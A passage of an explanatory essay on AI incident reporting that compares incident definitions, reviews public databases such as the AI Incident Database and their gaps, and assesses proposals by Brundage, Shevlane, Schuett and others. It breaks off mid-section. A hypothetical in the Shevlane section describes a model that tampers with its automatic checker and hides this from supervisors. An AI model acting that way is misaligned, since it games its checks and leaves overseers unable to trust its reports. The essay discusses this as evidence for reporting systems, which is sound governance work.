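# Official and Centralised AI Incident Reporting: The Case and the Proposals

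## What is an AI incident, and what would an official reporting system be?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm or nearly causes it. Incident reporting means telling a responsible body about such events so that it can warn others, investigate or impose a penalty. Airlines, nuclear plants and drug makers have reported incidents for decades, usually to a government agency. AI has no established equivalent. Volunteers and research groups collect incidents from the press, a few recent laws require certain companies to report the most serious ones, and since 2020 researchers and policy groups have proposed more thorough systems.

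AI incidents vary widely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a $25.6 million fraud that AI helped to carry out, explicit deepfakes, and an accident in which an AI system deleted all of a company's code. The paper covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that people can use for many tasks. This breadth is part of the difficulty because, while a plane crash is an aviation matter wherever it happens, one language model may do damage in a bank, a school and a clinic in the same week.

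### From flaw to harm

In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives its doctors a language-model assistant that reads their notes and drafts prescriptions. When a note is untidy, the model sometimes drops a decimal point and turns 0.5 milligrams into 5, and nobody has noticed. This flaw is a *hazard*, a condition in a system that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

Wei and Heim, who take their terms from safety engineering, would split this stage in two. In their terms, a "hazard" is the flaw itself, which exists even while the model is on the developer's test servers, and a "situation" begins once the hospital has switched the assistant on and the flaw can affect a patient. The distinction is useful to engineers, but discussions of reporting mostly use one word for both.

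The assistant drafts a dose of a heart drug that is ten times too high. The pharmacist doubts the figure, rings the ward and corrects it. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Three weeks later the assistant makes the same mistake during a night shift, no one queries it, and the patient ends up in intensive care, which makes this a *harm event*.

In Wei and Heim's scheme, near misses and harm events are both incidents, while hazards and situations are "issues". The distinction affects who finds out about a problem. Someone has to look for an issue by testing the model or red-teaming it (deliberately attacking it to find flaws), while people can notice an incident through its effects. So the developer's testers are the most likely to know about the decimal flaw, the pharmacist knows about the near miss, and the night staff know about the injury. The pharmacist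 cannot tell whether forty other hospitals run the same assistant, and if she corrects the error without reporting it, none of them will hear about it. Medicine has its own reporting channels, but staff might well report the error there as a prescribing mistake, without mentioning the software.

### What counts as an incident

The hospital case looks simple, yet the two definitions that people most often cite disagree about the pharmacist's phone call.

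One definition comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that a non-governmental group compiles, largely from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is "implicated". The word "alleged" reflects that the editors record what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true. Roughly, a system is "implicated" if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The AI need not be the only or main cause. An AI-related harm at a hospital, for example, would stay in the database even if a tired nurse and an understaffed night shift also contributed to it.

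The editors count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the outcome, which is a stricter test than the everyday phrase suggests. It counts if a worker unplugs a robot that has become dangerous, but usually not if the robot senses its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because that safeguard is built in. A bank employee who steps in before a customer pays a fraudster who is using a cloned voice is also an outside factor and, by analogy, so is the pharmacist.

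The analogy is imperfect because Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and organisational workflows. If the hospital sends every draft prescription to the pharmacy for checking, one could argue that the pharmacist is a safeguard working as designed, and that there was no near harm to record. That would be odd, since other hospitals could learn most from catches like hers.

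The database puts flaws that have not yet led to any event in a separate category, the "issue". It added this category because some submissions did not fit its definition of an incident, which McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call "eventy". Their paper, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, reports that two years after the public launch there was a backlog of submissions that described real risks but no actual event.

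The other definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, require actual harm. In their wording an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

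- injury or damage to people's health, mental health included
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD defines a "hazard" in the same words as an incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. A clarifying note classes near misses as hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows that the organisation still sorts events this way.

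| Stage of the hospital case | Plain term | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant can misread a decimal point | Hazard | Issue | Hazard |
| The pharmacist catches a tenfold dose | Near miss | Incident | Hazard |
| A patient goes to intensive care | Harm event | Incident | Incident |

For the OECD's definitions, Perset and Aranda built on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, which tended to use "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. They also wanted each country to remain free to decide how much of either it would deal with. The resulting category of hazards is very broad, and includes both a flaw that no one has ever triggered and a wrong dose that a phone call kept from reaching a patient. For thinking about reporting systems, the wider sense of "incident", which covers both harm and near harm, is more useful, because a near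 miss is an actual event that the people involved can describe. A legislator might still prefer the narrow sense for a legal duty, since it is easier to establish that someone was harmed than that someone almost was.

Usage is not converging either. At a workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026, two presentations gave conflicting definitions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) offered a working definition of an "AI-induced incident" that requires the system to have caused harm, and it put attacks on AI systems in a separate category. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) presented a draft international standard on what an incident report should contain. The draft's definition covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses, even though the draft grew out of the OECD's reporting framework.

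*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most of the ones written for policy require harm to have occurred. It also notes that recent laws leave the general term undefined and regulate narrower classes, such as the "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act. A count of AI incidents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

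### Official, centralised, mandatory

Discussions of reporting systems use three adjectives that are easy to confuse but describe different properties. Wei and Heim, for example, write that researchers have called for "official or centralized" systems, as if the two words were interchangeable.

An *official* reporting system is one that a government sets up, runs or at least gives authority to, so that it can receive reports. An *independent* database belongs to a non-governmental group. A public body's involvement is not enough to make something a reporting system. The OECD is an intergovernmental body, but its monitor finds incidents by sorting news articles, and the OECD describes a channel for open submissions as still under development.

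A reporting system can be *centralised* or *federated*, depending on where the reports end up. In a centralised system, reports from many organisations or sectors go to one body. In a federated one, several bodies keep their own records but use a common format and exchange data. Having many systems is not enough to make them federated. Wei and Heim describe American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have imposed at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, and the resulting fragmentation makes it hard to combine the data.

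Under *mandatory* reporting, the law requires named parties to report defined events, and they may face penalties if they don't. *Voluntary* reporting involves no such duty, and those who run it often offer confidentiality or some legal protection to encourage reports.

The answers can be combined in different ways, as Wei and Heim's review of American industries shows. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, is official, central and voluntary. Pilots and other aviation workers use it to report their own mistakes and close calls. The Food and Drug Administration's system for medical devices is also official and central, but manufacturers must report malfunctions to it. Stanford University, rather than a government, keeps a central national database of dam incidents, which draws on federal programmes, professional bodies, dam engineers and private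 collections. The Coast Guard's National Response Center centralises only the intake of reports. The public can use it to report oil spills, railway accidents or suspicious activity at sea, and it passes each report to the agency responsible.

The clearest federated design for AI incident reporting is a proposal from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports in one framework. Any federation needs a shared form, and governments have begun work on one. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items for an incident report, seven of them compulsory. Countries could use these items in both mandatory and voluntary schemes while deciding for themselves how to respond.

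Companies also exchange warnings with one another, but this differs from incident reporting. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry association of leading AI developers, runs a channel through which its members tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes sharing as a continuous exchange among many parties for collective learning, and reporting as a formal one-way notice to an authority after an incident, for oversight. The FMF takes no part in mandatory reporting. Such a channel is private and voluntary, and a regulator may learn nothing from it.

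### Learning and accountability

Once the patient is in intensive care, people will want to know what happened, for one of two purposes. Safety learning means using reports to prevent similar events. Accountability means using reports to penalise those responsible for harm or order them to put things right.

Both purposes require the same facts, some of them embarrassing. Perhaps the ward had stopped double-checking the assistant's drafts after two weeks, or an engineer at the developer had seen decimal errors in testing and thought them too rare to matter. If the hospital and the developer tell all this to a body that only studies failures, other hospitals can fix their procedures within days. But if that body can also fine them, their lawyers will advise them to write as little as the law allows. Wei and Heim give this as the central reason why the two aims call for different designs. They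 argue that a voluntary scheme in which companies report straight to their regulator will not work if fear of a fine keeps them quiet.

They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than changes in behaviour, but this result fits what people in other fields say about fear of liability. However, keeping reports out of court would also keep them from injured patients' lawyers.

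The rest of the design involves similar trade-offs. Anonymity makes frightened employees more willing to speak, but makes it hard for investigators to ask them follow-up questions. Near misses are especially useful for learning, and few people would think it fair to punish anyone for them. Mandatory systems, however, tend to emphasise accountability and mostly cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm. An agency with no power over an industry may win its trust more easily, but can do little about a company that behaves badly.

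The conflict between accountability and learning is limited, because accountability also prevents harm by discouraging carelessness. Wei and Heim cite a study in which identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average where American states required firms to report data breaches to the state's attorney general, possibly because the requirement deterred lax security. Voluntary reports are also not always made for learning. A patient who chooses to complain to a regulator may mainly want a penalty imposed. Wei and Heim accept that one system can in theory serve both aims, but they found few that do. They suggest that a government wanting both may have to build separate systems, as American aviation has done.

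A common definition and a common form would not settle the hardest question, which is who should collect the reports and with what powers. The dispute over AI incident reporting is largely about this choice. The draft standard that Garris presented lists 36 items of data for describing an incident, but it expressly leaves aside who should own and operate a reporting system, who must report, and to whom. A regulator could demand the hospital assistant's logs and fine its developer, but would hear only what the developer had to disclose. An agency without those powers could promise confidentiality, but would depend on voluntary reports. An independent group could publish whatever it learned, but could not compel anyone to give it information.

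## What do independent incident databases record, and what do they miss?

The AI Incident Database, the best-known public record of AI incidents, started as a spreadsheet. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor recounts starting it in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and had no shared record to learn from. According to the database's own history, the compilers found early entries through Google, reading the promising links on the first three pages of results and leaving out anything hypothetical or academic. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, supported the project at first, and a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

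### From news story to database entry

Suppose a local news site reports that a robotaxi has blocked an ambulance. Anyone can submit the article through a form on the database's website, giving its web address, author, date and full text. An editor then checks the submission against the source. In their guide for editors, Atherton and McGregor call such an article a "report", meaning a piece of evidence. The incident is a separate record that the editors write.

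To decide whether the article supports such a record, the editor asks five questions:

- Did a specific event take place?
- Does the source establish that an AI system was involved?
- Did the system help to cause what happened?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm?
- Is the evidence adequate?

The blocked ambulance passes the test. A chatbot outage, a model's poor benchmark score, or a laboratory demonstration of an attack would usually fail it. A leak of data that a company had gathered to train an AI system would usually fail too, if the cause was a failure of ordinary access controls.

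The editor next searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor gives the event a new number, a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The editor also names the system's developer, whoever deployed it and the people it harmed or nearly harmed. Many titles contain words such as "reportedly" or "allegedly". If a regulator later looks into the obstruction, its notice becomes another report under the same number. The database therefore has separate totals for reports and incidents. It held 6,173 reports on 14 May 2026, according to McGregor's slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page in mid-November 2026 was number 1828, though the number of distinct incidents may be slightly lower because editors retire duplicates.

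The last step is classification, for which the database hosts several taxonomies that researchers can apply to its entries. One, from CSET, separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, describes what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as "known" or "potential".

Annotators have classified far fewer incidents than the database has collected. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the database held more than 750 incidents, annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them and the other taxonomy to 188. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now use language models to classify incidents because, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*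 (2026), the number of reports is making careful human review impractical.

### Other collections

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions and reviews them before publication. Its scope is wider, and its entries include a dispute over the images Adobe used to train its picture generator and scientific journals' publication of papers with AI-written introductions. It listed 905 incidents in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AI Incident Database, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*.

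The AI Vulnerability Database collects weaknesses instead of events. It is modelled on the public catalogue in which security researchers give each known software vulnerability a standard identifier. Each entry describes how a model, dataset or system can fail in security, ethics or performance, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October 2026, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. This does not mean it has found ten times as much harm, because it includes hazards and does not have an editor check each event against five questions. The monitor takes its news articles from Event Registry, a commercial service, and software sorts the events and writes a justification for each label. For example, it classed a story about funding for AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because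 nobody had yet reported any harm. The OECD warns readers not to present the monitor's contents as its official view.

### What the databases have achieved

These collections have given researchers, journalists and standards bodies material to work with. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, says it helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common reporting framework, and that the framework in turn prompted work on incident standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its European telecommunications counterpart, ETSI.

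The database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025, according to McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026). Teachers also use it. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes a class exercise in which students read ten incident summaries, picked one, and worked out who was responsible, who was harmed and what anyone had done about it.

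Publicity has also created a problem for the database. In early 2026 its blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later a *Guardian* headline said that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, take the episode as a sign of how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully someone needs to make them.

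### Nine gaps in reporting practice

The most systematic comparison is by Agarwal, of the Indian government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and Nene, of a defence institute in Pune. They searched for AI incident repositories, chose the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC for close study, and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. They then downloaded the May 2024 public data and looked for weaknesses.

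| Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No standard definitions or categories | Some AIAAIC entries would not be incidents under other definitions, and neither database's data made severity easy to judge |
| Bias and misclassification | People review and classify entries by hand, each with their own background |
| Too few data fields, and incompatible ones | The two databases had only six fields in common |
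| Little motive to report | Reporting was voluntary and brought no reward |
| Few people reporting | Four named people had submitted about half of the AI Incident Database's incidents |
| Poor data sharing | Neither database let other software query it directly, and AIAAIC showed its harm data only to premium members |
| Missing sectors | Media, entertainment, sport and the arts supplied 21% of AIAAIC's incidents, while telecoms and electricity were underrepresented |
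| Missing countries | The United States, Britain and China accounted for about 60% of AIAAIC's incidents |
| Low awareness | Few people submitted reports |

Agarwal and Nene counted the common fields, submitters and countries, but they did not survey anyone about motives or awareness, so those two gaps are inferences, though plausible ones. The finding about four people partly reflects how much of the collecting the database's editors did themselves, since two of the four, Daniel Atherton and Khoa Lam, were editors. A few months later, Paeth and colleagues thanked 96 named submitters, whose reports came from some 1,200 different websites.

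### What the press notices

The AI Incident Database relies heavily on large English-language news outlets. In Agarwal and Nene's data, the *Guardian* supplied the most reports (143), followed by the technology site The Verge and the *New York Times*. Journalists choose stories that will interest readers, and their choices affect which events the database records and in how much detail. McGregor observed in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) that the incidents with the most reports tend to be the more damaging or sensational ones. A robotaxi in a flooded road is more likely to make the news than a misplaced decimal point that a pharmacist corrects.

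Editors do use other sources, and under their guide they should choose a regulator's notice, court filing or company disclosure where one is available. Four of the five incidents on the home page in mid-November 2026 rested on statements by organisations that were affected, were directly involved or represented a victim. One statement was a notice from the Japanese city of Toyooka about a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall during a trial. The notice gave the time, place and number of passengers, but listed the cause as "unknown" because the investigation had just begun.

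### What the editors cannot find out

Missing information about causes is a particular problem for a database with these aims. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) notes that the database's main intended users are product managers, risk officers and engineers. An engineer who wants to avoid repeating a failure needs to know which component failed and under what conditions, and news articles seldom include those details.

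Paeth and four colleagues, who had all worked on the database or its taxonomies, examined this difficulty. They went through its more than 750 incidents, picked out those that were hard to handle under the editing rules, and grouped the problems into four themes.

Incident databases can have difficulty dating harms that unfold over time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm went on for years as families fell into debt and lost children to foster care. Editors must still give the incident a date and decide whether to record one incident or one for every family.

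Repeated incidents are also hard to record. A translation tool can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and investigators sometimes group a dozen or more car crashes without publishing enough detail to tell them apart. Harm to society as a whole is even harder to record. One entry concerns a claim that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer suffered an identifiable injury, but the editors judged that the event belonged in the database.

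Finally, the editors often lack facts that the developer has. In other cases nobody has the facts, because the system kept poor logs, someone destroyed the logs, or a customer altered the system in ways its developer never saw. Nobody can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI, either. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even a mandatory reporting system would have to work with missing information. They do not say how often each problem arises.

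Wei and Heim assess the databases from outside, by reviewing the research literature and reporting in nine American industries. They call the databases good first steps, but find that they lack support from industry and government and often lack the information needed to learn safety lessons. They also doubt that a database can do much for accountability beyond making the public aware of harm. Their evidence is thinner than Agarwal and Nene's, consisting mainly of earlier studies and the AI Incident Database's own list of top contributors, most of whom come from civil society. But McGregor agrees about the lack of support. He writes that the network of companies and governments he had hoped would share incident data has not appeared, and he blames this largely on companies' fear of lawsuits.

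### Why a count is not a rate

A rise in the number of entries does not show that AI systems have become more likely to cause harm each time someone uses them, though newspapers and policymakers often treat the count as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, cited the AI Incident Database for a 50% yearly rise in reported incidents between 2022 and 2024. The figure is a fair description of the database.

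Suppose, for example, that many hospitals use the prescribing assistant from the earlier example. In the second year they use it three times as much, and its developer has halved the rate at which it harms patients. Meanwhile, journalists have become more interested in medical AI, and the database has gained another editor.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions drafted | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
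| Harm events per 10,000 prescriptions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harm events | 100 | 150 |
| Share of harm events that the press covers | 5% | 10% |
| Harm events in the press | 5 | 15 |
| Share of those that editors enter | 60% | 80% |
| Database entries | 3 | 12 |

The number of entries has quadrupled, while the number of injured patients has risen by half and the risk per prescription has fallen by half. Someone who sees only the last row cannot tell which of the other figures changed.

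Editors' effort alone can change the counts considerably. The database added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, against 101 between August and October 2025, judging by the ranges in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundups* of November 2025 and August 2026. About 15 of the 148 concerned Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around its election, so he looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. He warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurs in a place. The 148 also included a 2021 wrongful arrest in Maryland.

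Late additions like this one also change the totals for past years, as Our World in Data cautions in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicles, so counts for the latest months will tend to be too low.

The entries also differ in severity. One entry covers a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Another covers a fraudster's attempt to get money from a Florida couple with an AI-generated picture of their missing puppy.

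Whether AI incidents appear to be rising or falling can depend on what they are compared with. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention, yet have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is not a rate of harm either, because the volume of AI news depends on product launches and stock prices as well as on how much people use AI.

Abraham and colleagues were able to check the database against official figures in one field, autonomous vehicles. California requires companies that test these vehicles on its public roads to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database never had more than four autonomous-vehicle incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 none. Shifting one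 series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.199. The researchers also used each series separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database's series included crashes of Teslas under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. Monthly counts between zero and four are also bound to be erratic. Still, no one could have reconstructed the state's record from the database alone.

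The mileage figures also made it possible to calculate an incident rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of database incidents was roughly flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. That fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.27), so it does not establish that the cars became safer. Deepfakes have no comparable measure of use, so Abraham and colleagues had to estimate it from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, which is at best a rough guide to how many fake videos people make.

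### Money, agreement and access

Some of these gaps are mainly due to a shortage of labour. Atherton's search in Kosovo shows that an editor with time can find incidents the international press has ignored, and more editors, covering more languages, could do the same elsewhere. Money would also pay for classifying old entries and for separate databases on particular kinds of incident, both of which McGregor lists among the project's needs. He describes a tight budget and rising bills. In November 2025 alone, the site transferred as much data as nearly 80,000 downloads of the whole database would.

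*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for automatically matching each new report to incidents already in the database, which would save editors much of their searching. But automation cannot supply details that a report left out, and MIT cautions users of its tracker that reports vary in quality and depth.

The databases use incompatible definitions and data fields, and fixing this requires agreement among their operators more than it requires money. The operators could adopt a common format without help from any company, although they would have to give up some of the differences that suit each database's purpose.

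The databases depend on whoever holds the records to provide the hospital assistant's logs, the developer's test results and the near misses that staff corrected without telling anyone, and having more editors would not change that. They also depend on the record holders for the figures needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. A developer may know how many prescriptions its assistant drafted last year, but it has no duty to tell a volunteer editor. In California, the companies disclosed their mileage because the law required it.

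## What did Brundage, Shevlane, Schuett and their co-authors propose?

The volunteer editors of independent incident databases cannot make a company hand over its logs. Wei and Heim write that, because of weaknesses like this, the literature on AI governance "has called for official or centralized incident reporting systems". They cite three works. One is *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a 2022 blog post by Miles Brundage and others at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The others are *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), and Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022).

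Such a call is not the main purpose of any of them. The blog post mentions that OpenAI may publish some statistics, Shevlane's group describes a way to pass on worrying test results, and Schuett interprets a European rule on risk management. Two other texts by overlapping groups of authors come closer: *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), and *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023). Wei and Heim cite both elsewhere in their paper. Even these two texts treat government as a possible recipient of reports or source of later rules, and do not design a system for it to run.

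### A neutral party between developers

By 2020 many AI companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of checking whether the companies followed them. Brundage and colleagues looked for ways companies could make claims that others could verify. Their report has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, several universities and several think tanks. It makes ten recommendations, on subjects including outside audits and secure computer chips, and spends about two pages on incident sharing. According to a note in the report, the listed authors do not necessarily endorse everything in it, so some of the 59 may not support the incident-sharing proposal.

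Sharing incidents helps with verification because outsiders learn what to ask. Once one developer has admitted that its prescribing assistant drops decimal points, a hospital can ask every other supplier whether it has tested for the same fault. A company that regularly publishes its own incidents also gives some evidence that it is looking for them. Brundage and his co-authors add that showing it had published all of them would take some further mechanism.

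They define an incident as any "undesired or unexpected behavior" of an AI system that has led to harm or might do so. This covers more than events that cause harm or nearly do, because a model that has misbehaved only in a laboratory could cause harm one day. The definition may be narrower in another respect. A voice-cloning tool that works perfectly for a fraudster does what its user wants, so it counts only if "undesired" refers to the wishes of the developer or of society.

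The information can be public or private, and the organisation involved can be named or anonymous. The authors list the four combinations briefly, and the hospital assistant can illustrate them:

| | Organisation named | Organisation anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The developer publishes a case study of the decimal error under its own name | A database publishes the case study without the developer's name |
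| Private | Members of a closed database can see which developer had the problem | Members can read about the problem but not whose it was |

Public accounts under a company's own name already existed on a small scale. The authors mention Microsoft's analysis of the failure of its chatbot Tay. For information that companies would not publish themselves, they thought that five things were necessary:

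- a process that protects organisations from undue damage to their reputation, for example by removing their names
- a trusted, neutral third party that collects private information from each organisation under a non-disclosure agreement and anonymises it
- an organisation that runs an online database, with encryption and passwords for private entries and a way to submit new ones
- the means to publicise the database, so that people contribute to it and use it
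- researchers who watch the entries for patterns and lessons

The third party could be separate from the organisation that runs the database. In the hospital case, the developer would give its logs and test results to the third party, which would remove the names of the developer and the hospital and pass the report to the database. A researcher there might notice that two other companies had reported similar trouble with untidy notes, and warn everyone who builds such assistants. None of this requires a government, and the third party presumably could not tell a regulator who had made the report unless its agreement with the developer allowed it.

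Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small market. If only three companies sell prescribing assistants, each can probably guess whose assistant has failed, and an account vague enough to prevent this may be too vague to help an engineer. Brundage and colleagues recognised the general problem and asked for work on other methods of protecting reputations while keeping the information useful.

They formally recommend that "AI developers should share more information about AI incidents, including through collaborative channels". They also want developers to commit publicly to routine sharing and to explain how they will do it. At the end of the discussion, they add that over the longer term, experience with incident sharing could inform "any eventual government efforts" to require or encourage reporting.

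Elsewhere in the report, they write that governments and other oversight bodies are needed to align developers' incentives with the public interest, and that private audits should complement regulation rather than replace it. But they propose incident sharing mainly for safety learning, and mostly deal with accountability separately. One of their starting questions is how a regulator could trace the steps that led to a crash by a self-driving car. For accountability in such high-stakes uses, they recommend audit trails, which are records of how a company developed and deployed a system, and they want standards bodies to work out the requirements.

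The 2020 report therefore supports a centralised system but not an official one. It also offers little support for the reason Wei and Heim give. The AI Incident Database was then a pilot that volunteers and contractors were filling from public information, and Brundage and colleagues cite it as a first step towards what they wanted. They complained that companies bear the downsides of publishing a failure while others get most of the benefit.

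### Later versions of the idea

Some later proposals gave government a larger role. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues tried to quote everything relevant from the small literature on AI incident reporting. They include a 2020 response to a European Commission consultation, in which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked the Commission to consider establishing a central repository of AI incidents. GovAI noted that "a broad coalition of researchers" had already proposed one.

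In GovAI's version, national authorities and testing centres would use the repository to learn how AI systems commonly fail, and the Commission could use it to adjust its rules. GovAI expected businesses to be wary of contributing, and suggested anonymity, payments or legal requirements to address this. It also pointed to the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a central store of drug companies' periodic safety reports. GovAI's proposal is close to an official system, and Wei and Heim could have cited it for their claim.

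Shahar Avin and eleven of his co-authors on the 2020 report returned to the subject in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a three-page article published in *Science* in 2021. According to the passages that Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, incident sharing "could become a regulatory requirement", and "until then" governments or others could encourage voluntary sharing, for example by letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party. The article seems to treat voluntary sharing more as a stopgap than the 2020 report did, which presented a legal duty as something that might eventually follow from experience.

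The *Science* article also simplifies the arrangement by having the third party both anonymise the information and run the portal. In these passages, the article does not specify who would receive the reports once the law required them. A neutral body that has promised companies anonymity cannot easily collect mandatory reports, because an authority could not then check who had complied. According to Wei and Heim, Avin and his co-authors also count only events that occur after a system's release, so they would leave out the laboratory cases that the 2020 definition includes.

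The OpenAI post that Wei and Heim do cite for their claim is much less ambitious. Brundage and seven colleagues write that in 2022 OpenAI is "actively exploring opportunities to share statistics on safety incidents", to make discussions of misuse more concrete. In another passage, which Stein-Perlman and colleagues quote, they add that many risks of language models are hard to measure and therefore hard to disclose in an accountable way. They also found that existing benchmark datasets often do not reflect the safety and misuse risks OpenAI sees in practice.

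Statistics are useful, but they are a poor substitute for reports. If a company publishes that it blocked 400 accounts for attempted fraud and also says how many accounts it has, outsiders can work out a rate, which no volunteer database can give them. But they cannot learn from these figures how any of the frauds worked or why the safeguards missed the first few attempts. The plan also left one company to choose which of its own figures to release and, judging by these passages, was neither official nor centralised.

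### Reports about models that have harmed nobody

Shevlane and colleagues use the word "incident" in an unusual way. Several of them, including Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and universities. Their subject is extreme risk, by which they mean harm such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

To reduce this risk, they want developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at attacking computer networks or designing weapons. They also want tests of alignment, meaning here whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Before a large training run, a developer would test smaller models that might give early warning. It would then test the new model at regular intervals during training, again before release, and often afterwards.

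In this scheme, incident reporting is an organised way for developers to tell one another, third parties or regulators about test results that are worrying or "otherwise noteworthy". An "incident" can therefore be a set of test results for a model that nobody outside the company has used. That is a hazard, and it would count as an issue under Wei and Heim's scheme. The authors also use the phrase "incident reporting" in its ordinary sense when they list "systems for incident reporting" among the ways to monitor a model after release.

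They propose sharing test results to help others avoid training dangerous systems and to keep developers accountable. They also suggest that regulators could in future keep lists of high-risk or banned training approaches and update them after a sufficiently worrying report.

Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever an automatic checker marks its work as correct. Tests show that the model has learned to tamper with the checker and hide this from its supervisors. The developer reports the result, and the regulator adds the training method to its high-risk list. Another company, about to train a larger model in the same way, sees the entry and changes its plans. A ban on the method would have forced it to change them. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest that, in a mature governance system, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

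The paper gives the list a single sentence and does not discuss how a regulator would establish that the method was to blame. One developer's results could hardly settle that, because the tampering might equally come from the training data, the size of the model or some accident of that run. The regulator would need reports from several developers, with enough detail about training to compare them. It would also need to know how often companies had used the method without trouble. Otherwise the most popular methods would look the most dangerous simply because they attracted the most reports.

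Still, an official recipient would be useful here, since a voluntary association could warn against a method but only a public authority could ban it. The authors add in their conclusion that policymakers "could establish a formal reporting process" for evaluations of extreme risk. Of the three works that Wei and Heim cite, this one comes nearest to proposing an official system. Wei and Heim's main text makes the proposal sound more official than it is, but their appendix leaves out the regulators, describing it as "a private system for AI developers to share dangerous model evaluation results".

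### What a report could give away

Test results can be more sensitive than accident reports. Shevlane and colleagues discuss four hazards of evaluating models for extreme risks, two of which arise mainly when developers share their results.

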